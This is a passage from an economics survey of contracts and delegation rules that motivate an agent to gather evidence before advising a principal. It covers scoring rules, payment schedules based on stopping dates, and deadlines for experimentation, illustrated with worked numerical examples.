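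The contract assumes that the truth comes out regardless of what the principal decides. An oil company that abandons a site on its geologists' advice may never learn whether there was oil. It then has to pay the geologists the same amount after every negative report, even if they did no work. In the one-test example, that payment is 0.5 and the payment for a correct positive report rises to 1, which doubles the agent's rent from 0.25 to 0.50.

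### One final report or many

Without discounting, the five-test contract consists of two prizes, 0.860 for a correct "good" and 0.700 for a correct "bad", and the agent could report once, at the end. Li and Libgober ask when one final report is enough. Their forecaster spends up to T periods looking for a telling piece of evidence, such as a red flag in a company's accounts. He finds at most one, and only he can recognise it. His reward, perhaps an endorsement, has a fixed maximum value and the principal has no other use for it, so she wants him to keep looking as long as possible.

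Choosing the prizes is difficult because his belief changes as he finds nothing. At any belief, the strongest incentive comes from two prizes that make him indifferent between the two guesses, as in the 2:1 example. Prizes chosen for his starting belief may be too weak later, while those chosen for his last belief may tempt him to guess at the start. As a compromise, the two prizes in the five-test contract make him indifferent at a belief of 0.449, between his starting belief of 0.500 and the 0.291 he holds before the last test.

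Li and Libgober prove that a single scoring rule can get as much work out of the forecaster as any dynamic contract in three settings: when finding nothing leaves his belief unchanged, when any evidence he finds settles the question, and when there is only one kind of evidence to find. In the third setting, the best rule may include a cautious option that pays something even if the forecast is wrong. This option encourages him to start by offering a decent reward if he ends up with an intermediate belief.

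As the agent becomes surer that the project is bad, he can give up and collect the prize for "bad" with little risk. If evidence is conclusive, lowering that prize over time discourages work at least as much as it discourages quitting, because an agent who keeps looking also collects it whenever the project is bad. If evidence is noisy, an agent who keeps looking loses less from the lower prize than a quitter does, because he may find misleading favourable evidence about a bad project and report "good".

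Li and Libgober prove that a contract that changes over time can do strictly better than a single scoring rule when favourable and unfavourable evidence are both noisy, provided that the agent has enough time and his belief drifts slowly while he finds nothing. In their ten-period example, the event has a prior probability of 2/3. Favourable evidence turns up in a given period with probability 1/3 if the event will happen and 1/10 if it will not; for unfavourable evidence the probabilities are 1/10 and 1/5. If looking costs between 0.041 and 0.049 per period, a changing contract can keep the agent at work for all ten periods, but a single scoring rule cannot. If the agent reported only once, at the end, he would backdate a late finding to claim a more generous early prize.

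### Letting the agent carry out the project

In Li and Libgober's model, the search ends with one piece of evidence. *Simple Contracts for Due Diligence and Execution* (Balmaceda, Caldentey and Cufré, 2025) studies an agent who privately watches a continuous stream of mixed evidence, as in Wald's problem. Working hurts him only by delaying an outside opportunity. The principal sees how long he works and, if the project goes ahead, how much it earns.

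The principal can fix the length of the investigation in advance and pay the agent a flat fee for his lost time. The agent then earns no rent and has no reason to lie, since his pay does not depend on his report. But the investigation continues for the agreed time even if the evidence becomes clear sooner, and stops then even if the evidence is still unclear. The flat fee works only because the evidence arrives without any effort that the agent could withhold. Alternatively, she can let the agent decide when to stop and base his pay on his recommendation and the project's return. He then investigates until he is confident enough in the project to recommend it or doubtful enough to give up.

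To make the adviser careful, the principal must ensure that he does worse by recommending a bad project than by giving up. Under limited liability, she cannot punish a bad recommendation more harshly than by paying him nothing. She can strengthen the incentive by paying him more for giving up, but then he can collect that payment without investigating.

Her other option is to have him carry out the project as well. If this costs him 5 and she pays him only out of good returns, he can lose up to 5 on a bad project, although he never pays her anything. Balmaceda and colleagues show that this arrangement lets her induce more stopping plans if his cost of carrying out the project exceeds the value of his outside opportunity. It can also reduce his rent. For some stopping plans, she pays an agent who does both jobs less in total than one who only advises, even though the payment has to cover the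 cost of the project. The rent saving disappears when she doesn't need to pay him for giving up. She then hands over only as much of the project as the plan requires, because it usually costs more when he carries it out.

Drug companies do something similar when they hire a contract research firm to run a feasibility study and offer it a role in later stages. In numerical comparisons, Balmaceda and colleagues found that the fixed investigation was better for the principal when the agent had a valuable outside opportunity or learned slowly.

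### A prize for being close, and truth seen through noise

Many forecasts concern a number, such as next week's electricity demand, rather than a yes-or-no question. Fan Wu's *Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (2026) studies an agent who observes the truth plus a random error and can pay to make the error smaller. The principal has a fixed budget that she cannot use for anything else. Wu asks when the principal should spend all of it on a single prize, which the agent wins if his report is within some distance d of the truth.

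The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Let φ(x) be the density of the error before the agent scales it down, and let

η(x) = −xφ′(x)/φ(x),

the percentage fall in density when the error grows by one per cent. The cutoff prize is optimal for every cost function exactly when η never falls again after it has passed 1. Most standard error distributions meet this condition. For the normal distribution, η(x) is x². The reason is that greater precision makes small errors more likely relative to large ones. If the principal moves reward from large errors to small ones while keeping the agent's expected reward at his present precision the same, he gains more from becoming more precise.

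Suppose the agent wins a prize if his estimate is within d of the truth. If his errors are normal, the best d equals the standard deviation of the error he ends up with, unless he would refuse so narrow a target. For example, let the prize be 1 and his cost be 0.05 divided by that standard deviation. With d = 0.103, he chooses a standard deviation of 0.103, wins 68 per cent of the time and keeps 0.20 on average after his costs. With d = 0.08, he chooses 0.114, because he would often miss the target even with more effort. With d = 0.207, he chooses 0.134, because he can hit the target without much effort.

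Wu finds that a cutoff prize is still the cheapest way to obtain a given precision if the principal values the money she saves. This result requires a slightly different condition, which normally distributed errors also meet. The principal then uses the narrowest target that produces the precision she wants.

The truth may come out too late to base the payment on it, as when a consultant predicts a product's long-term profits and wants to be paid this year. The principal can then compare the report with an early indicator, such as first-year sales. Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, proves that with two possible states, any indicator that is even slightly informative lets her induce whatever learning the agent is capable of. But the cost can grow without limit as the indicator gets noisier. In the even-odds example, the prize for a correct report was 0.30.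 If the principal checks the report against an indicator that is right with probability r, the prize has to be 0.30/(2r − 1), which is 0.75 for r = 0.7 and 15 for r = 0.51. Her expected payment rises from 0.20 to 0.43 in the first case and 7.55 in the second.

Xia also compares indicators with different error rates. The first gives a positive reading with probability 0.7 in one state and 0.3 in the other, and the second does so with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. Neither is more informative for every decision, but motivating an expert always costs less with the first. In the even-odds example, if a positive reading points to a good project, the average cost to the principal is 0.43 with the first indicator and 0.51 with the second.

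### If the agent also gains from approval

The agent in these models cares only about his pay and his costs, but a drug company also wants its drug approved. In the earlier example of a single hidden test with λ = 0.2, suppose that the principal approves the project if the agent reports a success, and that approval is worth b to the agent whether the project is good or bad. The table shows the cheapest payments that make him test and report honestly if the truth always comes out. The last column shows the principal's expected payment if the truth stays hidden after a rejection.

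| Value of approval to him (b) | Payment for correct approval | Payment for correct rejection | Her expected payment | Her expected payment if rejection hides the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 1.45 |

The agent's interest in approval replaces the bonus for success, which the principal no longer has to pay once b reaches 0.5. But he can also get approval by inventing a success, so honest work must be worth at least b to him, and she must therefore pay him well for admitting failure. At b = 1 she pays 0.95 for a test that costs 0.05, which is worthwhile only if a discovery is worth more than 9.5 to her. If the truth stays hidden after a rejection, as it often will for a drug that never reaches patients, the discovery must be worth more than 14.5. A regulator that makes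 no payments to companies cannot use such a contract.

Whitmeyer and Zhang point to related problems where pay depends on the principal's decision, such as when a baseball scout earns a bonus if a player he recommended makes the team. In such cases, the principal may be unable to induce some kinds of learning, the agent may earn more, and the prospect of paying the bonus may distort the principal's decision.

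The temptation is weaker if the agent's gain from a bad project ends when the truth comes out. If approval is worth 1 to him for a good project but only 0.2 for a bad one, the payment for a correct rejection falls from 1.90 to 1.10. If the principal could instead fine him 1.90 whenever an approved project turned out to be bad, she would not have to pay him anything. An honest agent would never incur the fine, because a bad project never produces a success. With mixed results, even an honest agent would sometimes be fined, because one in nine projects approved at odds of 8:1 is bad.

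## Payments that depend on when the agent stops, 2015 to 2018

A principal can pay for a correct report only after learning the truth. Often the principal never learns it, and may observe only when the agent stopped. An unemployment agency, for example, can see when a worker takes a job but not which offers he turned down. Kruse and Strack (2015), in *Optimal Stopping with Private Information*, study how far a principal can influence the agent's choice by publishing a schedule of payments, one for each date on which he might stop. They liken the schedule to a posted price. The agent makes no report, so the principal doesn't have to give him a reason to report truthfully.

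Some research funding resembles such a schedule. Li points out that the US National Institutes of Health generally sets the amount for each project year when it first issues an award. Progress reports affect whether the money continues, but usually not the amount.

### The incentive to wait

In Kruse and Strack's model, the agent privately watches a number x that changes from one period to the next, and he must stop by date T. The number might be the wage on offer, or it might be a manager's belief that his company is bad, in which case stopping means closing the company.

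The marginal incentive to wait, written z(t, x), is the change in the agent's expected payoff if he stops at t + 1 instead of t, when the number stands at x. Suppose he receives f in each period before he stops, g when he stops and h in each period afterwards. Then

z(t, x) = f(t, x) + E[g(t+1, X_{t+1}) − g(t, x) − h(t+1, X_{t+1}) | X_t = x].

If the agent waits one more period, he receives f again, gets tomorrow's g instead of today's, and loses one period of h. His expected gain over stopping at the start is the sum of z over the periods he waits, so z is all that matters about his preferences over stopping dates.

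Kruse and Strack assume that z falls strictly as x rises, a condition they call dynamic single crossing. In job search, this means that the agent loses more by turning down a good offer than a bad one. They also assume that a higher x today makes higher values of x more likely tomorrow.

A cut-off rule tells the agent to stop as soon as x reaches a level b(t), which may vary by date. Under these assumptions, a schedule of payments can produce only cut-off rules, because everyone who stops at date t gets the same payment and an agent with a higher x has less to gain by waiting, both now and later. So if stopping is best for the agent at some x, it is also best at every higher x. The principal cannot use a payment schedule to make him stop at middling values of x but continue at high ones.

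The converse is the more useful half of the theorem. Any cut-off rule with finite cut-offs before the last date is implementable, which means that some schedule makes it the agent's best plan. The payments are

π(t) = E[z(t, X̃_t) + z(t+1, X̃_{t+1}) + … + z(T−1, X̃_{T−1}) | X̃_t = b(t)], with π(T) = 0.

Here X̃ is the constrained process, which moves as X does below the cut-off but stays at the cut-off whenever X would rise above it.

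### Three compounds

Suppose the agent can screen up to three chemical compounds, one a month, and will develop one of them. Each compound's quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, whatever the others were like. He sees it and must develop the compound at once or discard it for good. A compound of quality x is worth x to him, and screening another costs 0.05. If he discards one, he can expect 0.5 from the next, so

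z(t, x) = 0.5 − 0.05 − x = 0.45 − x.

Without payments, the agent would develop the first compound if its quality were at least 0.55 and the second if its quality were at least 0.45. The principal wants higher cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.6, perhaps because patients also gain from a better drug, but she sees only the month he starts development.

She works backwards from the third compound, which he has to take if he reaches it, and sets π(3) = 0. A second compound of quality 0.6 should leave him indifferent between developing it, which gives him 0.6 + π(2), and waiting, which gives him 0.45. So π(2) = −0.15, a fee of 0.15 for stopping in the second month.

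In the first month, he knows he will develop the second compound if its quality is above 0.6 and will otherwise keep waiting, which gives him an expected 0.45. The larger of the second compound's quality and 0.6 averages 0.68. Subtracting the fee of 0.15 and the screening cost of 0.05 leaves him an expected 0.48 from waiting in the first month. Developing a first compound of quality 0.7 must also give him 0.48, so π(1) = −0.22.

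The formula gives the same answer, and we don't have to work out what he expects at each date. At the first cut-off, z is 0.45 − 0.7 = −0.25. In the constrained process, any second compound better than 0.6 counts as 0.6, which lowers the average quality from 0.5 to 0.42. The average of z in the second month is then 0.03, and the two terms add to −0.22.

Without the constraint, the sum would be −0.30. The fee for stopping has to be 0.08 lower than 0.30 because an agent who stops loses the option of developing the second compound if it turns out well, and this option is worth 0.08 to him. A fee of 0.30 would be right if an agent who discarded the first compound were committed to taking the third, since he would then get 0.40 either way. Because he has the option, a fee of 0.30 would lead him to discard first compounds of quality up to 0.78.

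The constrained process makes this correction automatically. An agent whose second compound is better than 0.6 stops, and an agent at exactly 0.6 is indifferent between stopping and continuing, so neither gains from the chance to wait longer. To value that chance, the principal can treat the first agent as if he were at 0.6, and treat an agent at 0.6 as if he always continued to the end. This turns a problem with a choice at every date into a sum.

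If she wanted a higher cut-off, she would have to charge more for stopping. The schedule is unique, except that she can add the same amount to all three payments, because the agent has to stop at some date and will receive that amount whichever date it is. It is unique because x can take any value, so the agent may be exactly at the cut-off. In the earlier project, each sample doubles or halves the odds, so there are gaps between the possible beliefs, and a range of payments would produce the same behaviour.

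When there is no deadline, the payment schedule can be a single number. *Expected Supremum Representation of a Class of Single Boundary Stopping Problems*, a 2017 paper, proves for a class of such problems that a planner can move the agent's threshold by raising or lowering his payoff from stopping by a fixed amount. Suppose the agent can screen compounds forever at no cost, but 1 received next month is worth 0.9 now. He would develop the first compound worth more than 0.63. If he owed a fixed fee of 0.62 on starting development, he would wait for one worth more than 0.80, because he gains by delaying the fee.

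### What the principal gives up by not seeing the evidence

The principal gives up nothing if her own gain from waiting also falls as x rises and she cares about the stopping decision but not about who ends up with the money. Her ideal plan is then a cut-off rule, and some payment schedule makes the agent follow it. Kruse and Strack conclude that an unemployment agency with these preferences does not need to ask workers about the offers they rejected.

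If she also wants to make money, she must satisfy the participation constraint. In the example, even an agent with a worthless first compound expects 0.48 from continuing, so she could charge every agent another 0.48 regardless of when he stops. She can often do better by letting him choose between payment schedules. When x changes by independent random steps, and under some further conditions, Kruse and Strack prove that the most profitable mechanism asks the agent to report only the initial x, which determines his schedule. Repeated reporting leads to more complicated rules. In *Optimal selling time with evolving private information* (2021), a higher report at one date weakly lowers the threshold for a sale at every later date.

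*On Incentive Compatibility in Dynamic Mechanism Design With Exit Option* (2019) considers an agent who reports in every period but may leave. If the payment when he leaves depends only on the date, he again follows a threshold rule, and the principal can move the threshold by changing the payment.

### Stopping with a verdict

*Mechanism Design for Stopping Problems with Two Actions* (Young Wu, 2018) extends the theory to an agent who chooses both when to stop and which of two actions to take, such as someone who tests a project and then recommends a verdict of "good" or "bad". Let x be the believed probability that the project is good. At date t, the principal wants the agent to report "bad" if x is below a(t), report "good" if x is above b(t), and take another sample if x is in between. She can make the payment depend on the date and the verdict, but not on the test results or on whether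 the project is actually good.

Write u_t(good, x) and u_t(bad, x) for the agent's payoffs from the two verdicts before any payment. The first must not fall as x rises, and the second must not rise. Wu proves that every such two-threshold rule is implementable if and only if, at every date,

E[u_{t+1}(good, X_{t+1}) | X_t = x] − u_t(good, x) never rises with x, and

E[u_{t+1}(bad, X_{t+1}) | X_t = x] − u_t(bad, x) never falls with x.

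Each expression is the agent's gain from giving the same verdict one period later. The conditions therefore require that the surer he is of a verdict, the less he gains by putting it off. They are necessary for implementing all two-threshold rules, though a particular rule may be implementable without them. (Wu's theorem, as printed, has both expressions falling with x, but the proof uses the opposite direction for "bad".)

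Sequential testing, as Wald studied it, satisfies the conditions. Suppose the agent gets a fixed reward for a correct verdict and a smaller one for a wrong verdict, perhaps through his reputation. His belief next period equals his current belief on average, so giving the same verdict a period later lowers his expected payoff by c, the price of one sample, whatever he believes. Both expressions therefore equal −c at every x. The conditions would fail if the difference between the two rewards grew over time, because an agent who was already confident would then gain the most by waiting.

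Wu's slides *Mechanism Design with Stopping Problem* (2014), from an earlier stage of the work, contain a short argument for why the thresholds hold. An adviser can recommend cancelling a project, starting production or continuing research. As his belief in the project rises, the value of continuing can't rise faster than the payoff from "start" or fall faster than the payoff from "cancel", because it is an average of what those two recommendations will bring later. If the principal sets the payments so that the adviser is indifferent between stopping and continuing at a(t) and b(t), continuing is better between the two thresholds and worse outside them.

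The payment for a verdict is therefore the payoff the agent expects from continuing at the threshold, minus his payoff from giving the verdict there. In both the paper and Wu's thesis, *Dynamic Mechanism Design without Transfers* (2018), the agent's payoff is u − p, which would make p a charge. But the formulas for p give the gain from waiting, and the principal has to add that amount to the payoff from stopping rather than subtract it. In the example of the compounds, the gain from waiting at the second cut-off was −0.15, so the agent had to lose 0.15 by stopping. With p = −0.15 in u − p, he would receive 0.15 instead.

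### Changing the price of a sample

This example uses the earlier project, with even odds and samples that are right with probability 2/3. The agent pays 0.05 per sample and gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The principal can't see the results, but she can count the samples. The table shows what the agent does if she pays or charges him a fixed amount per sample.

| Payment to him per sample | His net cost per sample | Odds at which he stops | Chance of a wrong verdict | Mean samples |
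|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.10 | 2:1 or 1:2 | 0.333 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 4:1 or 1:4 | 0.200 | 3.6 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 8:1 or 1:8 | 0.111 | 7.0 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 16:1 or 1:16 | 0.059 | 10.6 |

The size of a test is the probability that it passes a bad project, which here equals the chance of a wrong verdict. Paying the agent 0.03 per sample makes the total payment depend only on when the agent stops, and it cuts the size from 0.2 to 0.111. Wu concludes that a principal can obtain a Bayesian test of any size by adding the payments to the agent's losses from wrong verdicts "or, equivalently, to the cost of the samples".

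The equivalence is exact when the test is symmetric between the two verdicts, as in the table. Changing the price of samples moves both thresholds outward or both inward. A principal who fears bad approvals more than missed opportunities wants the thresholds at different distances from even odds, so she also needs a payment that depends on the verdict.

For instance, suppose approval is worth 4p − 3 to her at belief p, as before. She pays half the 0.05 cost of each sample, and a bonus of 0.5 for the verdict "bad". The verdict "good" is then worth p to the agent, and "bad" is worth 1 − p + 0.5. The difference is 2p − 1.5, half of what approval is worth to her, and he also bears half the cost of each sample. He therefore faces her problem at half scale, so he samples while the odds are strictly between 1:2 and 16:1, just as she would if she ran the tests herself at 0.05 each.

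The payments work only if the principal can count the samples, since otherwise the agent could collect them without testing. This problem does not arise in Kruse and Strack's model, because the agent keeps receiving new information until he stops.

### An agent who only wants approval

Unlike the agent in the table, a company that profits equally from the approval of a good or a bad drug does not care whether its verdict is right. If only the company sees the results, payments based on dates and verdicts can have very little effect.

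Suppose approval is worth v to the agent in either state. If he stops after t samples, he ends up with

v + π_t(good) − ct if he says "good", or

π_t(bad) − ct if he says "bad".

His belief appears in neither line. Let M be the largest of these amounts over all dates and both verdicts. His expected payoff from any plan is an average of such amounts, so it can't exceed M. But he can get M for certain by choosing the best date and verdict in advance. A plan that depends on the results can do as well only if every combination of date and verdict it might lead to gives him exactly M. The principal must then refund each further sample in full and pay v more for "bad" than for "good".

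So she can at best make him indifferent. Suppose v is 1 and she wants him to say "good" when the odds reach 8:1 and "bad" when they fall to 1:2. She could pay 0.05 per sample and 1 for every "bad". He would end up with 1 whatever happened, and she would pay 0.84 on average. He would be as willing to say "good" without looking at anything as to follow her rule, and he would not read the results if doing so took any effort.

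Asking the agent to report each result as it comes in would not help, because if the payments depended on his reports, he would report whatever paid most. This case technically satisfies Wu's conditions, which allow payoffs that do not vary with x. It violates Kruse and Strack's requirement that z fall strictly, since z is −c at every belief.

A stake in being right restores the incentive. Suppose approval is worth 1 to the agent if the project is good and 1 − Δ if it is bad. If the principal pays him 1 − Δ/4 for saying "bad", then "good" is worth more to him than "bad" by

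(1 − Δ + Δp) − (1 − Δ/4) = (Δ/4)(4p − 3).

This is her own problem scaled by Δ/4. If she also leaves him with a fraction Δ/4 of the sampling cost, he strictly prefers her rule. With Δ = 0.8, the payment for "bad" is 0.8 and his net cost per sample is 0.01. But the incentive is weak. Following her rule is worth only 0.006 more to him than saying "bad" at once, and only 0.0006 more with Δ = 0.08. As Δ approaches zero, the payments approach the full refund and the bonus of 1 that left him indifferent.

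If the truth comes out later, the principal herself can give the agent a stake in the decision by paying a bonus when an approved project proves to be good. A bonus for a success that everybody can see has the same effect. Li and Libgober similarly describe their own exercise as designing a decision problem for a single agent.

When results are public, the principal doesn't have to rely on the agent's report of them. She can base approval on the evidence, as McClellan does, and payments too, as in the 2026 scheme for refunding part of the cost of trials. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) base the agent's reward on the data and design it so that an agent with an ineffective product can't profit on average, no matter when he stops.

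### Fees the agent cannot pay

Under Kruse and Strack's formula, the agent often has to pay, which limited liability forbids. Only the differences between payments affect his behaviour, so the principal can raise every payment by the same amount until none is negative. In the example of the compounds, fees of 0.22, 0.15 and 0 become payments to the agent of 0, 0.07 and 0.22. The principal then pays 0.11 on average instead of collecting 0.11.

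Limited liability can make an implementable rule cost the principal more than it is worth to her. The schedule that gave the agent her testing problem at half scale pays out 0.45 on average, for decisions worth 0.21 to her. She could recover the money with an up-front fee, because he expects 1.01 from taking part, but only if he can pay it.

A hard budget like the one Fan Wu imposes on forecasting prizes also limits which rules the principal can implement. If she can spend at most 0.10 on the agent who screens compounds, she can't raise the second cut-off above 0.55, and if she sets it at 0.55, she can't raise the first above 0.60. Payments per sample are even harder to fit into a budget, because nobody knows in advance how long the testing will last. If she has 0.30 and pays 0.03 per sample, the money runs out after ten samples, and from then on the agent stops at 4:1 or 1:4, as he would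 have without her payments.

If the principal could charge the agent who only wants approval, she could sell him approvals at 1 each and refund his sampling costs. He would break even whatever he did, and she would make 0.16 on average if he followed her rule. Under limited liability she can't charge him, so she has to pay him to accept rejection. The odds can't reach 8:1 before the third sample, so she can refuse any earlier approval and lower every payment by 0.15. This reduces her average cost from 0.84 to 0.69 but still gives him no reason to look at the results.

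## Limiting experimentation without payments, 2016 to 2025

A principal who can neither pay nor charge the agent can still restrict what he may do. Economists call this delegation. The central question is how much discretion she should give an agent who knows more than she does but may be biased. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) traces this question to Holmström's work of 1977 and 1984.

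Hörner and Skrzypacz, in a 2016 survey of research on learning, use a simple example, restated here in terms of a project's length. Suppose the right length is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 year. Only the agent knows it, and he always wants 0.1 years more. The principal loses the square of the gap between the actual length and the right one. Her best rule is to let him choose any length up to 0.9 years. If the right length is below 0.8, he chooses the length he prefers, which is 0.1 too long. Otherwise he chooses 0.9, which is the average of the right lengths in those cases and so the best length for her if she knows only that the right one is at least 0.8. The cap reduces her expected loss to 0.0087, from 0.0100 with no cap. If she fixed the length herself, her expected loss would be 0.083.

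### A deadline for an agent who wants to continue

*Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016) applies this idea to evidence that arrives over time. The agent divides his time between a safe task with a known payoff and a risky project. As in the funding models, only a good project can succeed. Its successes arrive at random at rate λ, and after the first one both sides want to continue the project forever.

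Both see how the agent spends his time and every success. But only he knows his starting belief θ, and he gains more from the project than the principal does, perhaps because a success would advance his career. If a success is worth h to a player and the safe task earns that player s per unit of time, the player's benefit-cost ratio is

η = (λh − s)/s,

which is higher for the agent. With a discount rate of r, a player who knew θ and controlled the project would stop when the odds fell to r/((λ + r)η).

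Suppose the odds halve with each year without a success, the discount rate is 7.7 per cent a year, and η is 0.2 for the principal and 0.4 for the agent. The principal would stop at odds of 1:2 and the agent at 1:4. The agent therefore wants to experiment for one year longer than the principal does at any starting belief above her stopping point, and he would overstate his belief if that gave him more time.

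Guo simplifies the problem by showing that only two features of a plan matter to either side. They are w₁, the discounted share of time that the project gets if it is good, and w₀, the share that it gets if it is bad. A player's gain over the safe task is

s[θηw₁ − (1 − θ)w₀].

For the plan "stop after two years without a success", w₁ is 0.79 and w₀ is 0.14. Choosing among such pairs is much like choosing a length in the one-shot example. The gain is also linear in θ, so when the principal must choose one plan for several possible starting beliefs, she needs to know only the average belief.

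The principal's best rule has a cutoff θ*. An agent whose starting belief θ is below θ* may do as he likes, and a more optimistic agent must stop when an agent with belief θ* would choose to. She sets θ* so that the plan this cutoff agent prefers is also the single plan she would choose for all agents with beliefs of θ* or more. If θ is uniformly distributed between 1/3 and 5/6, θ* is 1/2. The beliefs above 1/2 average 2/3, or odds of 2:1, at which she wants two years of experimentation. An agent who starts at 1/2, or odds of 1:1, also wants two years.

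| Agent's starting odds | Principal wants | Agent wants | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:2 | 0 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1:1 | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2:1 | 2 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| 4:1 | 3 years | 4 years | 2 years |

Pessimistic agents experiment for longer than the principal wants, because she leaves them free to choose when to stop. The most optimistic agents stop too early for her, because she cannot tell them from moderate optimists, who would use any extra time she allowed. Among agents with starting beliefs above 1/2, the deadline recovers about half of what she would lose by giving them complete freedom.

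The principal can apply the rule without asking the agent anything. She keeps what Guo calls a calibrated belief, the belief of an imaginary agent who started at θ*. While the real agent works without success, it falls according to

dp/dt = −λp(1 − p),

and at the first success it jumps to 1. The agent is free until it reaches his own stopping point, here 1:4, and then he must stop.

If bad projects also produce successes, but less often, a single success does not prove that the project is good. Each success raises the calibrated belief and so extends the deadline. For instance, if successes are four times as frequent on good projects, and the odds that the project is good still halve with each year without a success, every success adds two years. Guo compares the deadline to Google's treatment of Wave, a well-funded product that the company cancelled in August 2010 because it had not met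 the goal executives set.

Guo proves that the rule remains optimal after any history that can arise under it, so the principal does not need the power to commit to it. She knows that some agents work for too long, but not which ones. In the example, after 18 months without a success, agents who started with beliefs below 0.41 have already stopped. Given the agents who might still be working, her own belief is 0.59, above the 0.5 at which she would stop, so she lets the agent continue. When a pessimistic agent stops, she learns that he should have stopped a year earlier, but by then she also wants him to stop. At two years her belief is exactly 0.5, so she is willing to enforce the deadline.

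The proof requires that the density of possible starting beliefs not fall too steeply over the range below θ*. If it did, the principal might gain by banning some intermediate stopping dates, because more agents would switch to an earlier date than to a later one. A uniform density always meets the condition.

The principal also has to know how the agent's beliefs are distributed and how strong his bias is. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) drops the first requirement in a one-shot problem, where the best rule randomizes the agent's discretion. If she does not know his bias either, she should design the rule for the largest bias he could have.

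### Delays for an agent who wants to act now

Whether the principal needs to commit depends on the direction of the agent's bias. Suppose the agent in the one-shot example wants to act too early, and the decision is now made in real time. The principal would like to forbid the earliest dates and let him choose freely after that. But when he asks to act, she can infer that the right date is still ahead, and she would rather wait for it. He would foresee this and not ask. Hörner and Skrzypacz explain that she therefore has to commit to honouring his request. Guo found the same for an agent who wants to stop experimenting too soon.

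In *Delegating learning*, Escobar and Zhang (2021) study an agent who has this bias and also observes the evidence privately. In one example, a company's board (the principal) relies on a manager (the agent) to investigate a takeover. They start with the same belief about whether it is good. At a random time, the manager receives a signal that reveals the answer, with arrival rate λ₁ if the takeover is good and λ₀ if it is bad. The only drawback of investigating for the manager is the time it takes, and the investigation ends when the board invests. A good investment is worth V to the board and W to the manager, and each loses 1 from a bad one. They would agree if they knew the truth, but W is high enough that the manager would invest at once, while the board wants to wait for a signal that the takeover is good.

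With even odds, a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, signal rates of 0.9 and 0.8 a year, V = 5 and W = 20, the principal would get 2.25 if she could see the signals, and she gets 2.00 if she invests immediately.

If she acted on a reported good signal straight away, he would report one on the first day. Investing is worth 9.5 to him at that point, so a month's delay costs him 0.079. A month of looking reveals a bad project with probability 0.033, which saves him a loss of 1. (A good signal only confirms what he would have done anyway.) He won't accept a month's delay for this, but he would accept 0.42 of a month. The principal can arrange that by acting slowly on early reports and faster on later ones. Let τ(t) be the date on which she invests if he reports a good signal at date t. He is just willing to keep looking if

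λ₀(1 − p) = rτ′(t)(pW + p − 1),

where p is his current belief. The left side is what he gains by possibly discovering a bad project, and the right side is what he loses as the investment date moves back.

In this example, the best contract has a deadline of 14.4 months, at which the principal invests even if the agent has reported nothing. If a good signal comes on the first day, she invests at 7.9 months. If it comes at 6 months she invests at 10.5, and if it comes at 12 months she invests at 13.3. Once the signal is reported, both sides know the project is good and would rather invest at once, so she must commit to the delay. A bad project still receives investment with probability 0.38, when no signal arrives before the deadline. The contract is worth 2.10 to her.

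A longer search would catch more bad projects, but she would also have to wait longer after every earlier report. With no deadline, she would never invest in a bad project, but she would wait 31 months to act on a first-day signal. The contract would be worth 1.83, less than investing without any search.

The principal is better off dropping the deadline if the agent is less eager. With W = 12, after 22 months without a signal, his belief has fallen far enough that he too prefers to wait for a good one. From then on she can act on his reports at once. She has to delay acting on earlier reports only briefly, by at most 4.3 months, and the contract is worth 2.21.

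Escobar and Zhang prove that the best contract has one of these two forms when good projects produce signals faster than bad ones. When good projects are not faster, silence never makes the agent more doubtful, and a deadline is always best. The principal gains nothing from being allowed to reject some reported successes at random instead of delaying them.

They conclude that the FDA, which bears heavy losses from a harmful drug, should use long reviews, and that a board with a very eager manager should set a short deadline. The advice to the FDA rests on the strong assumption that the company also loses if it launches a bad drug. In an earlier version, Escobar and Zhang (2019) note that the principal cannot extract useful information if the two sides would still disagree after learning the truth. A company that profits equally from good and bad drugs is therefore as hard to control with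 delays as it was with payments based on dates.

With unlimited payments, the principal could solve the problem of the eager manager by charging him for investing and collecting a fee at the start. Under limited liability, a reward for good news makes the problem worse, because the manager could collect it by inventing a signal.

In *Benefiting from bias*, Ball and Gao also find that, in a one-shot setting where information is costly to the agent, the principal should sometimes rule out decisions that both sides would like. She caps high decisions. She also bans decisions close to the one the agent would have chosen without information, which gives him more reason to acquire it.

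### When the right to interrupt does harm

Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova (2025), in *Delegation of learning from multiple sources of information*, show that keeping the right to end the search and decide can hurt the principal, even when she can see the evidence herself, because the agent may respond by looking for different evidence.

In their model, the agent can look for proof that a project is good or that it is bad. He and the principal both see where he looks and what he finds, and delay is the only cost. They would agree on the decision if they knew the truth, but when uncertain he leans towards approval and she towards rejection. For the discount rates studied in the paper, he looks for evidence against whichever possibility he currently thinks more likely. If he thinks the project is probably good, he looks for proof that it is bad, and approves if he finds none for long enough.

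Suppose the principal and the agent each get 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, plus 0.1 for the decision each leans towards. Proof arrives at a rate of 1 if it exists and the agent looks for it, and the discount rate is also 1. Left alone, the agent looks for proof that the project is good when he puts the probability that it is good below 0.47, and he rejects it if that probability falls to 0.24. The principal would reject it at 0.28, so she uses her right to interrupt there.

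That makes searching for good news less valuable to him. He now does so only at beliefs below 0.40. Between 0.40 and 0.47 he looks for proof that the project is bad, although the principal wants him to look for good news. At a starting belief of 0.44, her right to interrupt reduces her expected payoff from 0.369 to 0.361. At 0.35, the right raises her payoff from 0.427 to 0.436, because the agent looks for the news she wants and she can stop him sooner.

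Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova prove that when the principal's and agent's preferences are close, the principal's right to interrupt the agent's search helps her at some beliefs and harms her at others. When their preferences are further apart, the right never harms her. At the belief where the agent changes source, she would then rather reject immediately than let him look for bad news, so her interruptions do not affect which source he uses. They compare only the arrangements with and without this right, and a principal who could direct the search would not need to give it up.

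### Three kinds of disagreement

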